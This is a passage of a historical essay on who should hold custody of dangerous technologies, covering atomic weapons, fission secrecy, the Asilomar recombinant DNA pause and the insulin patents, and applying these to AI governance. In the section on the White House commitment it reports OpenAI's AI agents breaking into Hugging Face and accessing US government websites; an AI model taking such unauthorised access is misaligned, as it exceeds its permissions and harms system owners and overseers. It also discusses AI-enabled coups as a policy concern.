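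To keep formal custody of weapons above 600 kilotons (about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb), the commission had to post civilians at bomber bases and on ships. The Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, complained that a civilian aboard a warship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. From 1956 the commission instead appointed the ships' captains and base commanders as its custodians, even though they were the officers who would use the weapons and the commission was supposed to keep the weapons from them.

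By the mid-1960s the commission had custody of about 1,800 weapons, some 6 percent of the stockpile, and stored them at military sites. In July 1966 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving up custody. The change would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year.

The armed forces trained about 1,500 people, took over the routine work and asked again for custody after each crisis, without ever seizing any bombs. Their growing expertise weakened the commission's strongest argument, that only its scientists understood the bombs. A custodian that depends on the technology's user for guards, storage and maintenance will find it hard to refuse that user for long. The commission also had no independent enforcer to appeal to. The president could uphold its custody, but he was also commander-in-chief of the forces that wanted the bombs.

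The *History of the Custody and Deployment* was written by the Defense Department, which won the argument over custody. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018) note in *OASOD, “History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons”* that censors removed many of the numbers. But the main story hardly flatters the department, since much of it is about how civilian custody became a formality.

Civilians could lose custody of the bombs and still control their use. *Guarding the guardians*, a study by the political scientist Peter Feaver, describes the original system as "assertive" control, in which civilians restrain the military directly. A nuclear weapon must always work when a president orders its use and never work otherwise, and measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. In 1962 the United States began fitting coded locks to weapons in Europe, so that soldiers could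 hold a bomb without being able to set it off. The locks provided some of the control that the commission's custodians had been meant to provide. But presidents also loosened their own control. In 1956 Eisenhower gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons to defend the United States against air attack.

Custody was even harder to define when allies were involved. American weapons in Europe were supposed to stay in US custody, which officials took to mean that nobody could gain access to one without permission except by force. In 1960 members of Congress asked whether this would still be true if an allied pilot took off with an American weapon to respond to an attack. Chet Holifield, the acting chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, accepted that the United States might keep custody while the aircraft was on the ground, but he had no doubt that it would lose custody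 once the aircraft took off.

### Promoting and policing

The commission's second problem was that it had too many jobs. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear power reactors under licence and lease the fuel from the government. The commission then had to encourage the new industry and also decide whether each reactor was safe.

These duties conflict even if everyone involved is honest. A cautious safety finding becomes an obstacle for an agency that wants reactors built. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build a new type of reactor near Detroit. The commission's safety advisers wrote that the available evidence was not enough to show that it would be safe. The commission issued the construction permit anyway and withheld the advisers' letter from the public. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

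In 1964 Congress ended the federal government's monopoly on owning fissile material. Companies could own reactor fuel, and by mid-1973 those producing power had to own it instead of leasing it. The government kept ownership of weapons material and the uranium enrichment plants. In the civilian industry, the Atomic Energy Commission had gone from owning the dangerous material to regulating the companies that owned it, while still promoting those companies.

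By the early 1970s, some of the commission's own researchers openly doubted the emergency cooling systems in the reactors it licensed. In 1974 Congress replaced the commission with a Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed and inspected reactors, and a separate research agency, which took over promoting nuclear power and making weapons. A 1977 law then brought most federal energy programmes together in a Department of Energy (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983, *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program*). That civilian department still designs and makes American warheads, although the armed forces have taken custody of the finished weapons.

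### Proposals for artificial intelligence

People now propose government custody for advanced AI, though they mean very different things by it. The most ambitious plans call for a national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people at nearly every task. The government would fund the programme through long contracts with AI and data-centre companies, making the government a very large customer. It would become a custodian only if the contracts gave it the resulting models.

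The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is more modest. The Department of Energy is to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and data and train AI systems for scientific research. The government owns important parts of this technology, but it leaves the companies' frontier models alone.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against an American crash programme on the grounds that rivals would see it as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it, for example by attacking its data centres. A government can defend a laboratory better than a company can, but taking one over may also give foreign governments a stronger reason to attack it.

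A government that wants the existing models could take over the companies that own them. The journalist Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that a few very rich owners should not control it. In the United States, a takeover would almost certainly take an act of Congress. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The Constitution would also require the government to pay the owners fairly. In September 2026 Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion, more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. The government faced no comparable bill for taking control of the atomic bomb because it had funded the bomb's development from the start.

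Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal suggested a cheaper option in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). The government would build and control its own computing centres and models and hire its own experts, alongside a regulated private industry. But private companies would keep their models, so this would do little about the danger from those models.

A government can also buy part of a company, and the Trump administration has done this in other industries. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. Two months earlier it had taken a single "golden share" in the steelmaker U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. By July 2026 enough Republicans supported federal stakes in private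 companies that Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused the party of hypocrisy.

A golden share is the more useful model for a custodian. A stake like the one the government holds in Intel would give the public some of an AI company's profits but almost no say over what it built. It would also give the government a reason to want the company to sell more, a smaller version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict. A golden share could let the government block the sale of the company's model weights or the release of a dangerous model, though the officials holding the veto would still need to know enough to use it.

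### The White House commitment

The US government took a different course in autumn 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also accessed websites belonging to two US government agencies.

On 29 September, company heads met Trump at the White House and signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give staff enough authority to stop the models from breaking into other systems. Outside auditors would check the controls and report to an independent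 board-level committee.

Trump called the document "morally binding" and, as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reported, compared it to a constitution. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the standards as voluntary, and the White House announced no means of enforcing them. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, identified the committee as each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the audits. On these terms the companies are stewards at most, and they report to themselves. (Whether a board can act as a trustee against its own company's financial interest is a separate question.)

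Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the commitment as a path towards an industry standard and a positive step in many ways, but notes that important questions remain open. Zuckerberg called it a start, but Pascal, the advocate of public AI, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

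Trump's main reason for leaving the work to the companies was that outsiders would find it very hard to get inside such complex models. Bradbury had said much the same about soldiers and atomic bombs in 1948. Bradbury was probably right at the time, but within two years the armed forces had trained enough people to do most of the work on the bombs. A government that lacks expertise can hire and train people if it wants to.

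The White House seemed to want some role. On the day of the signing, Trump suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, without specifying its members or powers. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Neither announcement gave the government custody of any company's models.

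### Concentrated power

The most serious objection to government custody is that it would give sole control of the most capable AI to states that already have armies, police forces and the power to tax. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A ruler who wants to seize absolute power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, he would need far fewer people to cooperate.

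Adam Thierer makes the broader point in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. This pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, particularly when the technology is a means of communication. But it doesn't settle whether the government should control a weapon, since few people think it should have let private companies keep atomic bombs.

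Defenders reply that leaving AI with companies doesn't avoid concentrated power. A handful of firms already control the leading models, and the public can't vote their chief executives out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that courts, elections and a military chain of command have restrained American presidents for two centuries, while nobody has tested any comparable restraint on the head of an AI company. This reply depends on the strength of a country's institutions, and it doesn't address the risk to people who live elsewhere.

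A government can also divide control within itself. In 1947 civilians held the bombs, soldiers were trained to drop them, the president decided whether to use them, and a committee of Congress oversaw all three. An AI project could copy this by giving one agency the model weights, another the power to run them, and a third the job of testing them. The atomic arrangement lasted about twenty years, gradually weakening because the president alone could change it. The 1946 act did not require Congress to approve transfers of control, and every transfer between 1950 and 1967 went through on a president's order. Future legislators could require Congress to approve each transfer.

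## The case for custody by scientists

Governments usually learn about a dangerous discovery from the scientists who made it. Until then those scientists control it, because nobody else knows how it works. Some people argue that scientists should use this early control to hold a technology back until they know how to handle it safely.

The argument is mostly about timing. A legislature may take years to pass a law, and rival countries may take longer to agree on a treaty, but half a dozen laboratories can agree by letter to put off an experiment. The scientists also understand the danger well enough to hold back the risky part and let the rest continue. If they wait unnecessarily, they can still publish the result next year, but they can't take it back once it is out. Waiting can also do harm, especially if the research might lead to a medicine, but people who hold this view think it usually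 does less harm than publishing too soon.

Scientists who hold back in this way are stewards, because no court enforces their promises to one another. Physicists tried holding back in 1939 and biologists in 1974.

### Keeping fission quiet

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about atomic bombs before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he thought of the chain reaction, in which a neutron (a particle from an atom's nucleus) strikes another nucleus and releases energy and more neutrons, which strike more nuclei. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart 1976) describes how Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions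 he then had in mind. They also found secrecy alien to science.

In January 1939 news reached New York that scientists in Europe had split the uranium atom. Szilard, who had moved there, wanted physicists to keep quiet about whether the splitting, or fission, released neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while to Szilard it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

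On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris, to say that a cable might follow asking him to withhold results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks. In March Joliot's group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

By then, Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. Fermi considered publication a basic duty, but Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller outvoted him, so he asked the journal to delay their papers. On 31 March their ally Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose a more careful scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so the submission date would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Prominent British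 physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr, the most respected atomic physicist of the time, went along with it despite his doubts.

Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that everyone would honour a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, he might also lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. An American news release had wrongly credited a laboratory in Washington with his group's discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already. On 22 April his group published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

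A year later the American physicists tried again. When Szilard raised secrecy with the US government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged this through the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. Journal editors sent papers on fission to his committee at the Council, which passed them around by mail and decided which to hold back. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

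Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission. Breit needed only a few editors to agree, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory that could do the experiments. The war also won support for the plan. As German troops overran France, Ernest Lawrence, who ran a major laboratory in California, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. The censorship later spread to other fields. TIME reported that so little open research remained that the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one.

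Before the committee existed, Szilard had already helped keep two important results out of print. One was a measurement by Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it. German scientists measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The other was a paper by Louis Turner predicting that a reactor would make a new element, now called plutonium, that could undergo fission. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but the effect is uncertain because Germany would still have needed an enormous industrial effort to build a bomb.

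The secrecy had limits. In June 1940 two physicists in California published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not seen its connection with bombs. Soviet physicists later noticed that famous American names had disappeared from the journals, and guessed why. The scientists' control was also brief. By 1943 most of them were working on the bomb under the Army, which decided even what they could tell one another.

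### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning an experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. He wanted to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard about the plan from one of Berg's students, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

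Within two years a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to cut and join DNA. In June 1973, after hearing about the technique at a conference, a group of scientists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a single day in April 1974. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, sets out the four recommendations they published that July:

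- Scientists everywhere should put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself.
- They should think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA.
- The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, should set up a committee to assess the dangers and write guidelines.
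- Scientists from around the world should meet early in 1975 to decide what to do next.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, no scientists in any field had ever before voluntarily adopted a moratorium on a new kind of experiment. Scientists everywhere appear to have kept to it. Berg had two advantages over Szilard. The National Academy of Sciences backed his group's request, and no rival seemed likely to win a war by continuing the experiments.

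About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had the final say on the invitations, and nearly everyone he invited was a leading molecular biologist. Sixteen journalists could attend if they filed no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

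Agreement was difficult because the scientists had suspended the experiments that might have shown how great the danger was. One working group proposed an elaborate classification of risks. When the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted that they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without such detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer, another organiser, demanded to know what had changed in six months.

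Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted the idea that scientists could use strains so weak that they would die if they escaped, in addition to keeping microbes inside the laboratory. This would let work restart before anyone knew exactly how dangerous it was. A group of virus specialists stayed up that night designing a safer virus.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how people harmed by an experiment might sue, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up making the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and settle the matter themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and participants approved it the next day with only four or five votes against. One of those was from Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, who objected that he had not seen the final wording.

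### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The Asilomar statement made containment part of the design of every experiment. Its second principle, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, was that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Low-risk experiments could therefore go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while a few experiments were too dangerous to do at all.

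NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules. The committee then spent more than a year turning the statement into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued in the summer of 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on open benches |
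| P2 | Limited access and precautions against airborne droplets |
| P3 | Air that flows into the laboratory, and safety cabinets for risky steps |
| P4 | Airlocks, sealed cabinets, and showers for people leaving |

The guidelines also graded the bacteria. The first grade, EK1, allowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a weakened strain, of which no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals or people to confirm the weakness. Scientists could partly substitute one kind of protection for the other. Cloning random pieces of primate DNA, which seemed especially likely to contain viruses that infect people, required either P4 with EK2 bacteria or P3 with EK3.

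The RAC's first members were scientists, and NIH soon added a political scientist and an ethicist. The committee advised the NIH director, who made the final decisions. Its power came from NIH's grants, which a university could lose if it broke the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval. NIH concluded that he had broken its rules and withdrew some of his funding.

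The RAC had real power over universities, but private companies could ignore it if they had no NIH grants. This became a serious gap after 1976, when investors founded Genentech to make medicines with the new technique. Congress considered several bills that would have covered companies but passed none. NIH invited companies to submit their plans voluntarily, and many did, partly to reassure their neighbours and avoid lawsuits.

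The rules loosened as evidence accumulated. In 1977 specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous epidemic germ. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed national approval. The committee also grew to 25 members in 1979, with seats for people who knew about law, public health, the environment and public attitudes.

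Supporters see this as custody working properly, with strict rules at first and looser ones once the scientists knew more. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the cloning experiments that worried people at Asilomar. The scientists showed they were willing to stop their experiments, but the risk may have been small from the start, in which case the rules prevented little and delayed some useful research.

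The committee later held public reviews of proposed trials of gene therapy, in which doctors put genes into patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, also reviewed these trials. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve them, though the RAC still discussed new kinds of trial. In 2019 NIH ended that review too, saying that it duplicated the FDA's work, and gave the committee a new name and a broader advisory role. The laboratory guidelines remain in force. Scientists also still review dangerous research elsewhere, including on a World Health Organization committee that oversees work with the remaining smallpox virus.

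### The questions left out

Critics of Asilomar object that the scientists chose which questions to consider. Baltimore set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people at the start, leaving the risk that an experiment would accidentally make someone ill. The participants knew more about this risk than the others and could address it without giving up their research.

Both of the omitted questions were already public. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports that in May 1973 a medical magazine assured readers that human genetic engineering meant "No Brave New World". *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes about eighty of the scientists informally debating the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering over beer at a summer school in Sicily in 1971.

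During the conference, an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, urged the participants to continue the moratorium until the public could take part. The signatories, who included molecular biologists, did not think the profession could wisely regulate the work alone. The organisers held no formal discussion of the letter.

Deciding how much accidental risk to accept is not purely a technical matter either. At an earlier meeting at Asilomar in 1973, described in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale argued that scientists trying to control cancer ought to accept some risk, and he was prepared to contemplate a few deaths. An expert can estimate how many people an experiment might kill, but the estimate doesn't tell anyone whether the experiment is worth it. (The political theorist Robert Dahl made this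 the basis of a general case against rule by experts.)

Defenders of Asilomar reply that a narrower question made agreement possible. The participants had three and a half days and nearly failed to agree on laboratory safety. If they had also tried to settle the future of human heredity, they would probably have left without any rules, and the experiments would have resumed anyway.

This is a good defence of the meeting, but a weaker one of the arrangements that followed, because NIH had years to consult more widely. The limits of the scientists' approach are clearest in the case of weapons, because making laboratories safer could not stop a government that wanted dangerous microbes. Soviet delegates attended Asilomar, and one of them told the closing session that science could remain undivided in a politically divided world. By then the Soviet Union had begun a large secret biological weapons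 programme, which later used genetic engineering. A treaty banning such weapons took effect a month after the conference, but it did not provide for inspectors.

### Researchers inside AI companies

People have proposed both kinds of restraint for AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that the genetic engineering model might suit AI that is widely accessible but very risky. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but the leading laboratories carried on. Berg's group had been able to start by halting its own experiments, whereas most signatories of the letter had no large training run to stop.

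AI researchers often learn what a new model can do before anyone else, so the argument from timing applies to them. But their employers own the model weights and the computers. Szilard could withhold his own paper, while a researcher who thinks a frontier model is dangerous can usually only argue against releasing it, warn the public or resign.

Anthropic began as an attempt to get around this problem. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. The company says it wants to create a "race to the top" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially and making other companies compete on safety. On this view, people who understand the danger should build the technology themselves, because otherwise less careful people will.

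The arrangement came under strain on 9 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that he left two months before his shares vested. Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but said that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to make AI behave as intended, agreed with much of the warning but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling AI much smarter than people.

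The case for staying is partly about access. Insiders can test a model before its release, see incidents that outsiders never hear about and influence how the company trains it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a philanthropic foundation to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, a job nobody outside the company could do. Researchers who stay also fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left.

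In an open letter on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked employees who prioritize safety to quit. He accepted that insiders have more information and resources than the public, but argued that safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe in order to continue work he loved. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit laboratory he founded in 2025, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

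In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res 2026), a long-standing critic of the AI companies, is less certain that it can be right to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than others. He argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the conditions that make it seem necessary. This is a useful test for people inside the companies. A researcher who makes a model somewhat safer may still speed up the race if the company uses that work to release the model sooner.

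Researchers who stay at an AI company may do more good there than they could anywhere else if their safety team can delay a release. Breit's committee could hold back a paper and NIH could withdraw a grant, but a safety team that can only advise has no comparable power. Its members' main influence may be the threat to leave, which becomes weaker each time they accept a decision they think is reckless. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public concern surged in the days after Coxon resigned and grew when the heads of AI companies themselves called for a slowdown.

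Some researchers leave for organisations that check AI companies from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains his move to METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. He worries that a company could lose control of its models without the public finding out, and he doubts that governments will restrain an industry they can't see into. But METR can examine only what companies show it, so outside evaluators still need cooperation from people inside.

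Benton would also like the companies to slow down together, much as the biologists did in 1974. An AI company that stopped alone would worry, as Joliot did, that its rivals would carry on and take the credit and the money. Berg and his colleagues needed nobody's permission to stop, but competition law restricts agreements between rival companies, and Benton warns that companies that agreed to restrain themselves could face antitrust liability.

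## The case for private trustees

The scientists who paused their DNA experiments in 1974 had no legal power to stop others from continuing. A patent, or a majority of a company's votes, gives its holder power that courts will enforce, even against people who never promised to be careful. Some people therefore want to give such rights to a private body that exists to serve a purpose, such as a university committee or a foundation. They think it can look after a technology better than a government or ordinary shareholders can.

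Supporters of private trustees prefer them to shareholders because shareholders have a financial stake in the decisions. Directors who turn down a profitable sale have to explain themselves to investors who wanted the profit and can vote them out. A body bound to a purpose has no such investors, so it can sell a medicine cheaply or hold back a product without anyone on its board losing a dividend.

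Advocates of private trustees argue that governments have many other things to attend to. American presidents gave up civilian custody of atomic bombs because they had wars to plan for. A private body doesn't have to fight wars or win elections. It may also work across borders more easily. In 1923 the University of Toronto considered asking a British government agency to manage its insulin patents throughout Europe. The agency declined, because a patent dispute in a friendly country could have embarrassed the British state.

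A private body can also start work before there is a law. When insulin went on sale, no country had an effective system for checking that medicines worked, so the university used its patents to supervise the factories itself. *Patenting in the public interest* (Cassier and Sinding, 2008) reconstructs this supervision from letters, licences and committee minutes.

### Why the discoverers of insulin took out a patent

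Severe diabetes used to kill people within months. In January 1922 doctors in Toronto injected a dying fourteen-year-old, Leonard Thompson, with an extract of cattle pancreas, and he recovered. The extract contained insulin, a hormone his body no longer made. Its discoverers were the surgeon Frederick Banting, the student Charles Best, the biochemist James Collip, and John Macleod, the head of physiology at the University of Toronto.

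The Toronto team that discovered insulin couldn't comfortably patent it. The medical profession's code of ethics barred doctors from profiting from a remedy or restricting its supply, and universities disliked researchers claiming their results as private property. But if the team published the method without patenting it, somebody else might patent it and charge whatever they liked. According to a history published by the University of Toronto, an early threat came from Collip, a member of the team, who suggested that he could patent his purification method himself. The director of the university's Connaught laboratories, a non-profit vaccine maker, persuaded all four researchers to sign an agreement not to take out a patent with a drug company while they began working with Connaught.

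In April they proposed a purely defensive patent, which the university would own. Once the method was public, they told its president, anyone could make the extract but "no one could secure a profitable monopoly". (Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *The Manufacture of Insulin* reproduces the passage.)

They soon learned from Edward Kendall, an American biochemist, that a patent could do much more. Kendall had patented the thyroid hormone thyroxin and let the University of Minnesota manage the patent. He wrote to Macleod that the university controlled its licensee's advertising, could inspect the factory and set the price. He also advised patenting insulin itself as well as the way of making it. A process patent loses its value when someone finds a better process, but that person would still need the owner's permission if the product itself were patented. Nobody knew the chemical structure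 of insulin, so the application described it by its effects, as an extract pure enough for doctors to give repeatedly that lowered blood sugar and relieved the main symptoms of diabetes.

Banting did not want his name on a patent, and the first American application named only Best and Collip. He agreed to be added because an American patent could be invalid if it left out a main inventor. In January 1923 the three sold their rights to the university for one dollar. The university extended its patent to 25 countries, including Japan, India and Australia.

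It is unclear whether a patient could have sued the university for neglecting its stated purpose, so in relation to patients it was closer to a steward than a trustee. Its power over manufacturers, however, came entirely from the law.

### The Insulin Committee's licences

The university managed the patents through an Insulin Committee that included three of its governors. The discoverers and the director of Connaught advised them. Although the university wanted to prevent a monopoly, one of its first steps, on 30 May 1922, was to give Eli Lilly, a drug company in Indianapolis, the exclusive right to make and sell insulin in the United States and Latin America for one year.

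The university badly needed help because Collip's method had failed on large batches, and from March to mid-May Toronto could make hardly any insulin. One patient died when the supply ran out, according to the Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *Resurrections in Toronto*. Lilly had chemical engineers and was near slaughterhouses that could supply pancreases. *Insulin at 100* (Badertscher and Rutty, 2020) reports that Lilly also set aside $250,000 for the work, about 6 percent of its capital. By the end of the year, Lilly was making pure insulin in large quantities.

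Lilly then tried to keep the market for itself. Contingent Magazine's *How To Make An Oligopoly* lists seven reasons the company's president, J.K. Lilly, sent his research director in January 1923 for Toronto to license only one maker in each major country. He argued that a single maker could charge less because it wouldn't have to bid against rivals for pancreases or spend heavily on advertising, and that Toronto would find one company easier to control. One company is easier to watch, but the committee would have had nobody to replace it with if it misbehaved. The committee refused, and also turned down a request to extend the exclusive licence until January 1924. It began licensing other companies in the summer of 1923.

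The new licences gave the committee control over most of the business:

- **Entry.** The committee assessed each applicant's scientists and inspected its factory. It turned away companies that it thought badly equipped, and any that insisted on selling another pancreatic extract for diabetes.
- **Quality.** The committee's own laboratory tested samples of what each company made.
- **Advertising.** Companies had to get their literature approved before they issued it.
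- **Price.** If the committee and a company disagreed about a price, three auditors would settle the matter. The company then had to accept their figure or give up its licence.
- **Royalty.** Companies paid the university 5 percent of their sales, which covered the testing and supported medical research.

The price term was useful largely because the committee knew what insulin cost to make. It knew this because Connaught made insulin for Canada and charged only enough to cover its costs. Rutty (2008), in *Couldn't live without it*, describes Connaught, the sole Canadian producer, as a public trust that stayed committed to the lowest possible price. A custodian that makes the product itself is harder to mislead than one that must rely on a company's accounts.

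### Lilly's own patent

In the autumn of 1922 a Lilly chemist, George Walden, found that insulin drops out of solution at a particular acidity. The insulin he collected this way was ten to a hundred times purer than any before it. Lilly applied for an American patent without consulting the committee. Its licence required it to hand over its foreign patents on improvements, but not those in the United States, its main market.

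The application covered purified insulin as well as Walden's process. The committee's patent lawyer, Charles Riches, warned that it could give Lilly a complete monopoly on American production. The committee spent months asking Lilly to narrow its claims, without success. It then backed a competing application from Philip Shaffer, a St. Louis scientist who had noticed the same effect.

In April 1923 Lilly gave way and agreed to hand its patent to the university, though it kept the right to use its brand name, Iletin, in the United States. The committee ruled that all licensees must likewise hand over any insulin patents they took out, so that the university could let the others use them, an arrangement called a patent pool. Accounts differ about whose idea the pool was. Cassier and Sinding credit Lilly, which did not want to be the only company sharing its inventions, while the University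 of Toronto credits Robert Defries, Connaught's assistant director.

Badertscher and Rutty are sympathetic to Lilly, which had paid for much of the development and could see that its competitors would benefit. Cassier and Sinding think Lilly gave up the patent partly because it valued Toronto's scientific help and did not want a public fight with the discoverers of insulin. Both accounts are plausible, but Lilly had valued Toronto's goodwill all along and still refused to narrow its claims. It changed its mind only after the committee had found a rival claimant and was preparing to license Lilly's competitors.

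### The British objections

The Medical Research Council (MRC), the British agency that took over Britain's insulin patent, doubted that the patent would survive a court challenge. Two of its scientists, Henry Dale and Harold Dudley, visited Toronto in the autumn of 1922 and thought the claims too wide and vague. They also argued that Toronto's finding, that an extract could replace a missing hormone, was a scientific discovery and so could not be patented. But no judge or patent office ever questioned the legitimacy of Toronto's claims. The MRC had predicted that a challenge was unlikely once people understood why a public body held the patent.

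In 1924 the MRC objected to royalties on moral grounds. Dudley had patented a British process, and the MRC would put it into Toronto's pool only if the university charged no royalties on it. The MRC believed that medical researchers' only good reason to hold a patent was to control manufacturers, and that patients ended up paying the royalties. The university replied that it tested North American insulin for free, whereas British companies had to pay for their tests. But Macleod acknowledged that someone with severe diabetes was paying the university a considerable yearly "tax".

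The MRC was right that the royalty gave the university a small interest in higher prices. But the royalty also let the committee run a laboratory without asking the companies or a government for money. When Squibb, one of the big American drug companies, tried to hire away the head of the laboratory in 1924, the committee was able to raise his salary and keep him.

Dale hoped that legislation would eventually let the British government license drug makers directly, making such patents unnecessary. But he also saw that in Denmark, which had no such law and where nobody could patent insulin, a local committee could not restrain a company that cared more about profit than quality.

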